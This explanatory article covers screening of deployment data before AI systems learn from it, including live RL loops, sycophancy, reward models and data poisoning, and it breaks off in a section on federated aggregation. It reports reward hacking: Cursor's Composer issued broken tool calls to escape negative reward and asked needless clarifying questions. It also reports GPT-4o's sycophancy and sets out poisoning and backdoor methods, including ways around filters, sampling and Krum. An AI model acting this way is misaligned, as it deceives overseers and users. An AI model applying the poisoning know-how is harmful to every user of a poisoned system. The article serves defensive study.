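# Screening deployment experience before it shapes an AI system's future behavior

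## How experience from use gets into an AI system

Deployment experience consists of records from an AI system's use that could later change the system. It includes conversations, ratings, task outcomes, updates from users' devices, and notes that an agent keeps for itself. An example is one unit of this experience, such as a conversation with its rating. Screening means estimating how an example would affect the system's later behavior before the system learns from it. Admission is the decision to let the system learn from the example.

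Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

### Basic terms

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often billions of them, and nearly everything the model can do depends on their values. The loss is a measure of the model's error. In ordinary text training it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight, so it shows which way and how steeply the loss would change if each weight moved a little. A training step moves all the weights a short distance against the slope:

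θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss on a handful of examples, ∇L is the gradient of that loss, and η is the step size.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a much smaller and more specialized set of data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so nobody has to supply the right answer. The score, or reward, is part of the training example, and a wrong score can teach the model the wrong thing even when the text is harmless.

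Continual learning means learning new things in sequence while keeping old skills. Online learning means learning from a stream of data as it arrives. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the learner samples each observation only once. A system that learns from its own use normally has to do both kinds of learning.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. New training adjusts the same weights that hold old knowledge, and can overwrite it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one after another. When each round of training repeated a single sentence in two formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts. With 24 varied restatements, questions and applications per fact, it correctly answered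 46%.

Researchers disagree about how much of a problem forgetting remains in large models. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers it less of an issue now, because large models have more capacity and developers can mix old training data in with the new. The news site Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The experiment with invented facts used small models, so it cannot settle the question, but it suggests that the form of the training data matters at least as much as model size.

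### Four routes from use to changed behavior

For most of the history of chatbots, developers have trained a model, frozen its weights, tested it and released it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this cycle and stresses that the model does not learn while users are talking to it. Experience from use still gets into the system by four routes.

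The oldest route is periodic retraining on logs. The developer stores conversations, selects some and trains a later version on them. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It excludes business customers' data by default. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users of its consumer plans choose whether their chats and coding sessions may be used to train future models. The company keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they do not.

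Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction is an example of this route. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* on a fixed collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.51% of the user messages, the user was retrying a request with feedback. The researchers had a model revise the answers that had drawn this feedback, then trained it to prefer the revisions. Filtering for quality raised the gain on a test of user preference from 2.5 points to 23.4.

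Frequent reinforcement learning on live feedback shortens the cycle from months to days or hours. The operator collects the results of the deployed model's actions, uses them to adjust the weights, and puts the new weights straight into service, as in the live training loop behind the coding tool Cursor. Fallah and colleagues built a small version in which one processor serves users while another trains an adapter on recent interactions and loads it into the running server. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft team had models play two text games and write down lessons from their play, then trained those lessons into the models' weights. Success rates rose over repeated rounds. The method uses no reward, so it is not strictly reinforcement learning, but it follows the same loop of acting, updating and redeploying.

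*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) points out that the faster a model takes in new information, the easier it is to steer toward false beliefs through injected data. Data poisoning is the general term for supplying examples or updates to make a learning system behave as the supplier wants.

Some operators never collect the experience. In federated learning, each phone or hospital computer trains a local copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a central server combines, typically by averaging. This keeps the data private, but it also means the operator cannot read them before accepting the update.

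The last route leaves the weights unchanged. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools over many steps, saves text to a memory store and reads it back in later sessions. This text can affect the agent's behavior immediately, even if an attacker planted it. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) recommends looking facts up in stored documents as the safer default when they change often, need tracing to a source or may need to be removed later. In its experiments, weight updates lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on facts that the updates did not cover. Stored text still needs screening, because a poisoned document store misleads a model just as a poisoned training stream does.

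*RADE* (2026) proposes a design for deployed language models in which quick changes go into memory. The weights should change less often, only in response to stable patterns, and with regression tests (repeats of old tests to check that nothing has broken).

### The quantity to estimate

Whatever the route, the question about a candidate example is how the system would behave with it and how it would behave without it. The difference is the counterfactual effect:

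Δ_B(S) = E[B(A(θ, U ∪ S))] − E[B(A(θ, U))]

Suppose a coding assistant with current weights θ sometimes helps with requests it should refuse. The behavior measure B is the percentage of a fixed test set of 200 such requests that the assistant fulfills, currently 4%. This week's candidate data contain 10,000 conversations. In 50 of them, the user objected to a refusal, the assistant gave in, and the user left a top rating. These 50 are S, the examples under examination, and the remaining 9,950 are U. The training procedure A covers every detail of the update, including the step size and the number of passes through the data. A(θ, U ∪ S) is the assistant after training on all 10,000 conversations, and A(θ, U) is the assistant after training without the 50. E denotes an average over the random elements of training.

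Suppose that B averages 7% after training with the 50 conversations and 5% after training without them. Their effect is 2 percentage points. Comparing the new assistant with the old one would have given 3 points, because it would have wrongly attributed to the 50 conversations a change that the rest of the data caused. The definition works the same way for an agent's memory, with the stored text in place of the weights and saving notes in place of training.

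An example's Δ_B depends on the rest of the data. If the other 9,950 conversations already include hundreds in which the system was rewarded for backing down from a refusal, 50 more may add little. If they include many well-rated refusals, those may offset the effect of the 50. A group's effect may also differ from the sum of its members' effects. For example, if one of ten near-identical conversations is removed, the other nine may still produce the same behavior.

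O'Neill and colleagues found that how well a model retained a fact depended strongly on the form of the data in later updates. They trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, varying the form of the training data for both. When the later facts came as repeated sentences, accuracy on the original fact was 9.0% or 7.8%, depending on the form of its training data. When the later facts came as varied examples, accuracy was 47.8% or 44.2%, an average gain of 37.6 points. Changing the original fact's training data had no clear effect.

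The order of updates also matters. When a system learns twenty facts one at a time, the first is followed by nineteen more updates and the last by none. Later updates can weaken or erase what was learned earlier, so an effect measured right after an update can shrink or disappear.

Chance also affects the result, through the random order of the data, the random starting values of an adapter and, in reinforcement learning, the randomness of the model's own outputs. Fallah and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model to keep to its instructions against an adaptive attacker and averaged nine trials, three training runs on each of three shuffles of the data. The final success rate was 43.9% with a spread of 8.5 points under the algorithm REINFORCE++, and 75.2% with a spread of 1.2 points under an algorithm based on self-distillation, which trains a model to match the answers it gives when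 it has extra feedback in view.

The larger those spreads are, the harder it is to measure a small effect directly. With a standard deviation of s between runs, and n runs each with and without the candidate examples, the standard error of the estimated difference is s√(2/n). If the reported spreads are standard deviations, reducing that error to half a point takes about 12 runs each with and without the examples at a spread of 1.2, and 578 at a spread of 8.5. Those runs test only one candidate group. Repeating them for each of 10,000 conversations is infeasible, so practical screening relies on estimates of Δ_B.

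The choice of behavior measure, B, also limits what can be detected. Under repeated-sentence training, O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which the model, after the twentieth fact, failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, 69% of the original rise in the log-probability of the earlier fact's sentence remained. A measure based only on answers would have recorded that fact as gone.

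### Why learning after release outdates safety tests

A safety test measures the model as it was at the time of the test. If the model then learns from use, its behavior can change and the old result may no longer hold. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that when models keep learning after deployment, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

Ordinary use can change an AI system's behavior without any attack. In a thought experiment from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a coding assistant called CodeBot passes its tests and then learns from users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses requests, many of them for legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, training for user satisfaction makes CodeBot less likely to refuse, and the original report on its refusals is no longer accurate. The Initiative judged in January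 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. Such drift is also less of a concern with periodic retraining, because a developer can test each new version before release.

Frequent updates make retesting harder. Chan argues that current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and that a model repeatedly given the same tests may adapt to them. To test a system with memory, testers can fill its memory store with synthetic notes, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* questions whether such notes can reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main constraint on learning in deployment is the loss of certification rather than computing time, because benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file,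 which an ordinary weight update replaces.

Somebody therefore has to find out how far a small update has moved the tested behavior, though none of this shows that such an update makes a system unsafe. When B is a safety test, Δ_B is the part of the movement due to the examples in question.

Two properties of an update affect how much trouble a mistake can cause. Updates are bounded if the system can drift only a limited distance from the version that developers tested, and unbounded if it can drift arbitrarily far. They are readable if a person can see what the system has retained, as in a text file of notes, and unreadable if the change is spread over millions of weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws both distinctions, using "legible" and "inscrutable" for the second pair. It treats both as matters of degree and considers unbounded, unreadable updates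 by far the riskiest. One reason is that an operator can delete a bad document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

Changes to weights can be bounded, but even a tight bound may not keep a model's behavior close to what it was. Liu and colleagues start from a compressed model that stores each weight as one of sixteen codes, so a whole interval of values rounds to the same code. Their method moves each weight only within its interval, so rounding gives back the released file exactly, and subtracting the update removes it. The model in use still behaves differently from the released one, and the researchers do not claim that the old validation carries over. In a sequence of six tasks, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, fell by 8.2 points after the first task alone.

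One weakness of readable updates is that if everything an agent has learned is in text files, the agent can copy those files and start new agents from them without access to the model's weights.

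## Learning from user feedback, and how it goes wrong

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains Composer, its code-editing agent, on users' reactions. It reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours.

### One cycle of Cursor's loop

1. The current version of Composer serves users while Cursor's software records how they respond.
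2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts all the model's weights toward higher reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests. One of them is CursorBench, which, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, consists of tasks from the working sessions of the company's own engineers.
5. If the tests show no significant drop, Cursor puts the new version into service and the cycle starts again.

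The speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning uses the model's own actions to estimate how each weight should change, and the estimate holds only for the version that took those actions. Even data from the current version, called on-policy data, gave Cursor a noisy signal, so each update needed a large batch.

Cursor's earlier loop for Tab, its autocomplete feature, shows how a reaction becomes a reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified scheme: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

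0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran A/B tests, which assign users at random to the old or new version and compare the results. The measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no margins of error for these figures.

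Some Composer models change less often. In April 2026 a user suspected that updates every five hours had made Composer 2 worse. Cursor's support replied in the forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026) that the model's weights were static, and blamed a bug and other problems in that user's session.

### Two exploits in Cursor's rewards

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases.

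Composer uses tools for tasks such as reading files or running commands, and it sometimes issues a broken tool call. Cursor at first discarded these examples as invalid. Composer then learned in training to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the chance of success is 20%, a real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. It has not said how it noticed the broken calls.

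The discarding rule was a simple form of screening, but removing bad examples from the data increased the incentive for the behavior that produced them. An operator who drops examples from a reinforcement learning loop therefore has to consider how their absence will affect what the model learns.

In the second exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary ones, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor saw the decline in its monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate of edits stabilized.

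Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when their work does not get done, so each hack works like a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less convincing for behavior that users enjoy or that harms them in ways they do not see during the conversation.

### The GPT-4o rollback

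In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Many users had liked the update in testing, but it made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

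OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the ratings' contribution is unknown.

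The new model did well on offline tests, including tests of behavior, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Afterward it added sycophancy tests to its release process, said behavior problems could now block a launch even when A/B results were good, and planned an optional early-access phase for some releases.

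OpenAI had no behavior measure B for sycophancy, so even a perfect estimate of the counterfactual effect Δ_B for its existing measures would not have screened out the ratings. Testing each change alone would not have been enough either, because the effect of the ratings depended on the other changes in the update.

### What users reward

Two reports from Meta measure the gap between approval and quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's responses would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-weight language model that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety.

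| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressively trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still talking. Both this version and the moderately trained one asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The helpfulness score dropped by 4% in the moderate version and by 16% in the aggressive one.

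Hearts also biased the reward model against refusals. Users seldom give a heart to a response that turns them down, so the model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. This is the same mechanism as in the CodeBot thought experiment, but measured in a real product. Han and colleagues tried filtering out such examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

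Their reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests, and hearts did go up when the company trained for them. The problem was the choice of what to predict, so a more accurate model would not have fixed it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained each version partly on conversations with earlier ones. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. The exception was version 12, which reduced the depth of engagement by 2.9% in the live test. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time,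 well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on internal test traffic it did so only 43.7% of the time.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model scored unreliably. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. The check needs no new users, but the threshold comes from one failure in one product. They also stopped using predicted thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users tended to skip the rating after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer or a friendly goodbye, so the predictor favored long answers and flattery. The ratings still help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning.

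A reward model also goes out of date. When Nie and colleagues tested theirs on preference data from later months, it picked the preferred answer about 55% to 60% of the time for fixed conversations and 50% to 55% for interactive ones. Guessing would give 50%. Any screen that relies on a learned model of user preferences would therefore need regular retraining.

### When outputs become training data

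A deployed model's responses shape its future training data, because users react to them and the operator trains the next version on those conversations. If training makes a behavior more common, the next batch of conversations contains more of it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The company later traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage a playful style tended to score answers higher when they contained creature words.

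The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. No ordinary safety filter would flag the data that caused this side effect. Some of the model's outputs then became fine-tuning data, which made the habit stronger. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The filter was easy to write once the company knew which words to look for, but by then several model generations had passed.

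Correcting the reward may not be enough to stop such a loop. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from their reward model's input so that it could not favor them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained was imitating the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. The team now cleans the prompts as well.

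Feedback loops make an example's effect harder to estimate. Δ_B covers only one update, but an example that changes the model slightly also changes the conversations used for the next update. If each update makes a habit 20% more frequent, the habit will be about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰) as common after ten updates. With an update every five hours, that takes about two days. Comparing each version only with the previous one would show ten small changes, so comparisons with a fixed older version are also necessary.

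### The threat model for a system that keeps learning

In data poisoning, someone causes the change on purpose. Most research on poisoning language models assumes a threat model (a statement of what an attacker can see, do and control) in which the data set is fixed. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who selects examples, alters them to produce some behavior and delivers them to a victim, who trains on them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers a more limited attacker, who can only reverse the labels in an existing set of comparisons between answers and cannot add new comparisons.

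Live learning turns this single event into a sequence. If θ_t is the system in round t, U_t the ordinary examples collected from it and S_t the attacker's examples, the next version is

θ_{t+1} = A(θ_t, U_t ∪ S_t)

An attacker poisoning a fixed data set must choose all the poisoned examples before training starts, but an attacker targeting a live system can choose S_t after seeing how θ_t behaves and adjust if the last attempt failed. A mathematical guarantee against poisoning a live system therefore has to cover attackers who adapt, unlike a guarantee for fixed data.

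Ordinary users see the system's answers but not its weights, its reward function or other people's data. They can act in any round, wait, or build up a record of normal use first. They control the prompts and ratings from their own accounts, but they don't directly control what the model writes or which examples the operator admits. Someone who writes text that the system will later read, such as a web page or a post, may not need an account. An attacker who knows the screening rule is more dangerous than either, and open-weight models let attackers practice in private.

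The sequence also has disadvantages for the attacker. Later training can erase a planted behavior, so the attacker may have to keep supplying examples, and each new batch gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

*The Like Trap* (2026) describes a gradual attack on AI agents that use a platform that recommends posts similar to those they have liked. The attacker's posts come in five stages. In tests with several models, the agents liked many posts from the first two stages in the first 100 rounds, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after round 100. The attack changes the agents' feed rather than their weights, but it still shows a weakness in judging examples one at a time, because an early post can matter mainly for what it leads the system to show next.

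### A single user's ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested whether one ordinary user could change a model for everyone. The attacker writes prompts and gives thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings like any other user, but never writes the model's answers. The attacker draws out an unwanted answer and then rates it up. If the operator trains on the ratings, the model may give that answer to people who ask an ordinary question.

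The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, with checks on the similarly sized Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers simulated the attacker's ratings and mixed them with a public set of ordinary feedback. In the standard setup, they poisoned 200 of 2,000 training examples. They trained the models with KTO, a method that uses single positive or negative ratings.

One goal was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. On two-option multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterward, depending on the form of the attack. With direct access to the training data, the researchers reached 97%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a routine capability test would not have revealed the attack.

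The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In the financial news experiments, the effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

Results were more mixed on open questions, which are closer to normal use. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model produced an insecure coding pattern in 60% of its solutions. Planting false facts was much harder. The model went back to its original answers when trained on up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to replace its knowledge.

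The attack's effect also depended on the training method. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers reported effects of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below 65%. They did not attack a live service, and commercial systems may have filters that would catch such ratings. Limiting how many ratings from one account enter training would be an obvious defense against a single user, though not against someone with many accounts.

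Because few users rate messages, an attacker who is a negligible share of all users may be a significant share of those who rate. In Meta's chatbot, users hearted only about 0.1% of messages. A million messages would yield about 1,000 hearts, and 200 more from an attacker would make up a sixth of the total. Han and colleagues also raised the share of hearted messages to 10% of their training data, so each heart counted roughly a hundred times as much as in a random sample.

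### Why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

The strongest evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

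The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training. In this half, the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, received half or twice that amount per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Under the 20-token rule, those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

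Fine-tuning, which resembles learning from use more closely, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Llama still behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

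The figure of 250 does not necessarily hold for other behaviors or larger models. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and the study did not establish how many examples a more complex one would take. Its largest model was also small by 2026 standards. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives later safety training. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect, and the rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

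When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect its success depends on how many separate training steps include poison. If so, an attacker could need fewer examples by spreading them thinly over many updates, and an operator who counts suspicious examples only within each update could miss the total. Nobody has yet shown this in a live learning loop.

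These results make a percentage a poor basis for screening. Suppose an operator admits a batch if at most 0.1% of its examples are bad. This rule allows up to 10 bad examples in a batch of 10,000, but up to 10,000 in a batch of 10 million, which is 40 times the number that was enough in the pretraining experiments.

Random inspection has the same weakness. If a batch of N examples contains k poisoned ones, and reviewers read m examples at random, the chance that they come across at least one is about

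1 − (1 − k/N)^m

If a batch of 100,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, reviewers who read 10,000 examples will almost certainly come across at least one. If a batch of 10 million contains the same 250, the chance falls to 22%, and the reviewers still have to recognize the example as poisoned. To keep the chance the same, the number of examples they read must grow in proportion to the batch.

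A filter that examines every example does better, but its success also depends on how many poisoned examples get through. To cut 250 poisoned examples to 100, it must catch 60% of them, and if the attacker submits 1,000, it must catch 90%. Even 100 may be too many. That number failed to create one backdoor, but Hillel and colleagues measured an effect from 100 poisoned ratings.

They also suggest that clean data protect so little because all the poisoned examples push the weights toward the same behavior, while ordinary feedback pushes in many unrelated directions and cancels little of that push. If this is right, a screen should look for groups of examples that would move the system the same way, even if those examples are a small part of the batch.

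## Federated learning, where the data cannot be inspected

In federated learning, the operator never receives the training examples, so it cannot search them for groups of similar ones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit models of the Chinese bank WeBank among the systems that learn this way.

### Federated averaging

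McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging. Training runs in rounds of four steps:

1. The server picks some of the participating devices, called clients, at random and sends them the current weights w_t.
2. Each chosen client k trains the model on its own n_k examples, usually for several steps, and arrives at new weights w_k.
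3. The client sends back only its update, Δ_k = w_k − w_t.
4. The server averages the updates, counting clients with more data more heavily:

w_{t+1} = w_t + Σ_k (n_k/N) Δ_k

Here N is the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold. Because clients train for several steps before reporting, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than one that averages after every step.

The server can measure an update's length, direction and similarity to the others, but it cannot identify the examples that produced it. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) warns that this opacity makes it harder for developers of medical systems to detect poisoning.

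### Secure aggregation

Updates can reveal private data. For example, McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model whose gradient shows exactly which words a user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a protocol that hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on 40, the server receives 43 and −35, which look meaningless separately but add up to 8. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), a practical version requires less than twice the communication and still works if a third of the devices drop out.

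The server can test the combined model, but it cannot remove one client's update from the sum, so it cannot measure that client's counterfactual effect Δ_B. It also cannot compare clients with one another, which most of the rules below require. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) proposes a protocol that both hides updates and resists malicious clients.

Operators have to either choose between secure aggregation and defenses against malicious updates or use a more complex system that supports both. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 federated learning platforms. Four of the nine from industry offered secure aggregation, and only three of the 14 listed any defense against malicious updates.

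### A worked example

Take a single weight and ten clients with equal amounts of data. Nine honest clients each send an update of 1.0, and an attacker sends −19. The mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so one client has reversed the direction of learning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general point: if the server uses any fixed weighted average, one client that knows the other updates can force whatever result it likes. ("Byzantine" is the technical term for participants that may send anything at all.)

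The median of the ten updates is still 1.0. Clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size, also helps. With a limit of 2, the attacker's −19 becomes −2 and the mean is (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7.

The median works so well here because the honest clients agree exactly. Suppose instead that they send nine evenly spaced values from 0.6 to 1.4, whose median is 1.0. If the attacker sends 0.6, the same as the lowest honest value, the median of all ten falls to 0.95. No update looks unusual, but after 100 such rounds the weight is 5.0 lower than it should be, a loss equal to five rounds of honest training.

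Clipping allows a similar drift. With m clients in each round, f of them malicious, and a size limit M, the attackers can move the average by up to fM/m per round, or TfM/m over T rounds. In the example, that is 0.2 per round and 20 after 100 rounds. Updates from honest clients often pull a weight back, because the drift increases the error on their data. Their data doesn't correct the drift if the weight matters only for inputs that none of them have, and a backdoor can rely on such inputs.

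### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbors and discards the rest. It gives each update a score:

s(i) = Σ_{j∈N(i)} ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖²

N(i) is the set of the m − f − 2 updates nearest to update i, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The server applies the update with the lowest score. The score counts only near neighbors because otherwise two attackers could cooperate, with one sending an extreme update to pull the center of the group toward the other's update.

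The guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 clients to tolerate f attackers, so ten clients can include at most three attackers. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and vary little compared with the true gradient. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with ten clients and one attacker, the gradient must be more than about 4.8 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest update. Updates from phones whose owners type about different things in different languages are unlikely to meet that condition.

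Krum can also fail against an attacker who knows the rule. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that an attack designed for Krum raised the error rate of a digit classifier from 10% to 90%. Krum keeps only one update, so if it selects the attacker's, that update is not averaged with any others. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) found that Krum made the paper's attack more effective. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead.

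### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two rules that treat each weight separately. For weight j, the coordinate-wise median is

g_j = median(Δ_1j, …, Δ_mj)

The trimmed mean drops the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest. With β = 0.1, it drops one value at each end in the ten-client example and returns 1.0. Both rules work only if attackers are a minority, and the trimmed mean also requires β to be at least as large as their share.

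Yin and colleagues also assumed that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Even then, no rule can remove the attackers' influence entirely. If attackers are a fraction α of the clients and each client has r examples, the unavoidable error for well-behaved (strongly convex) problems is at least on the order of

α/√r + 1/√(rm)

Recruiting more clients shrinks only the second term. If the attackers' share stays the same, the first term falls only when each client has more data.

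Guarantees against attackers can also weaken as models grow. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error that attackers cause can be √d times the best achievable, where d is the number of weights. For a billion weights, √d is about 31,600. The mathematical guarantee therefore offers little protection at that scale, although this is a worst case and does not predict how a real model would behave.

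### Norm clipping

Clipping leaves an update's direction alone and limits its length:

Δ_k ← Δ_k / max(1, ‖Δ_k‖/M)

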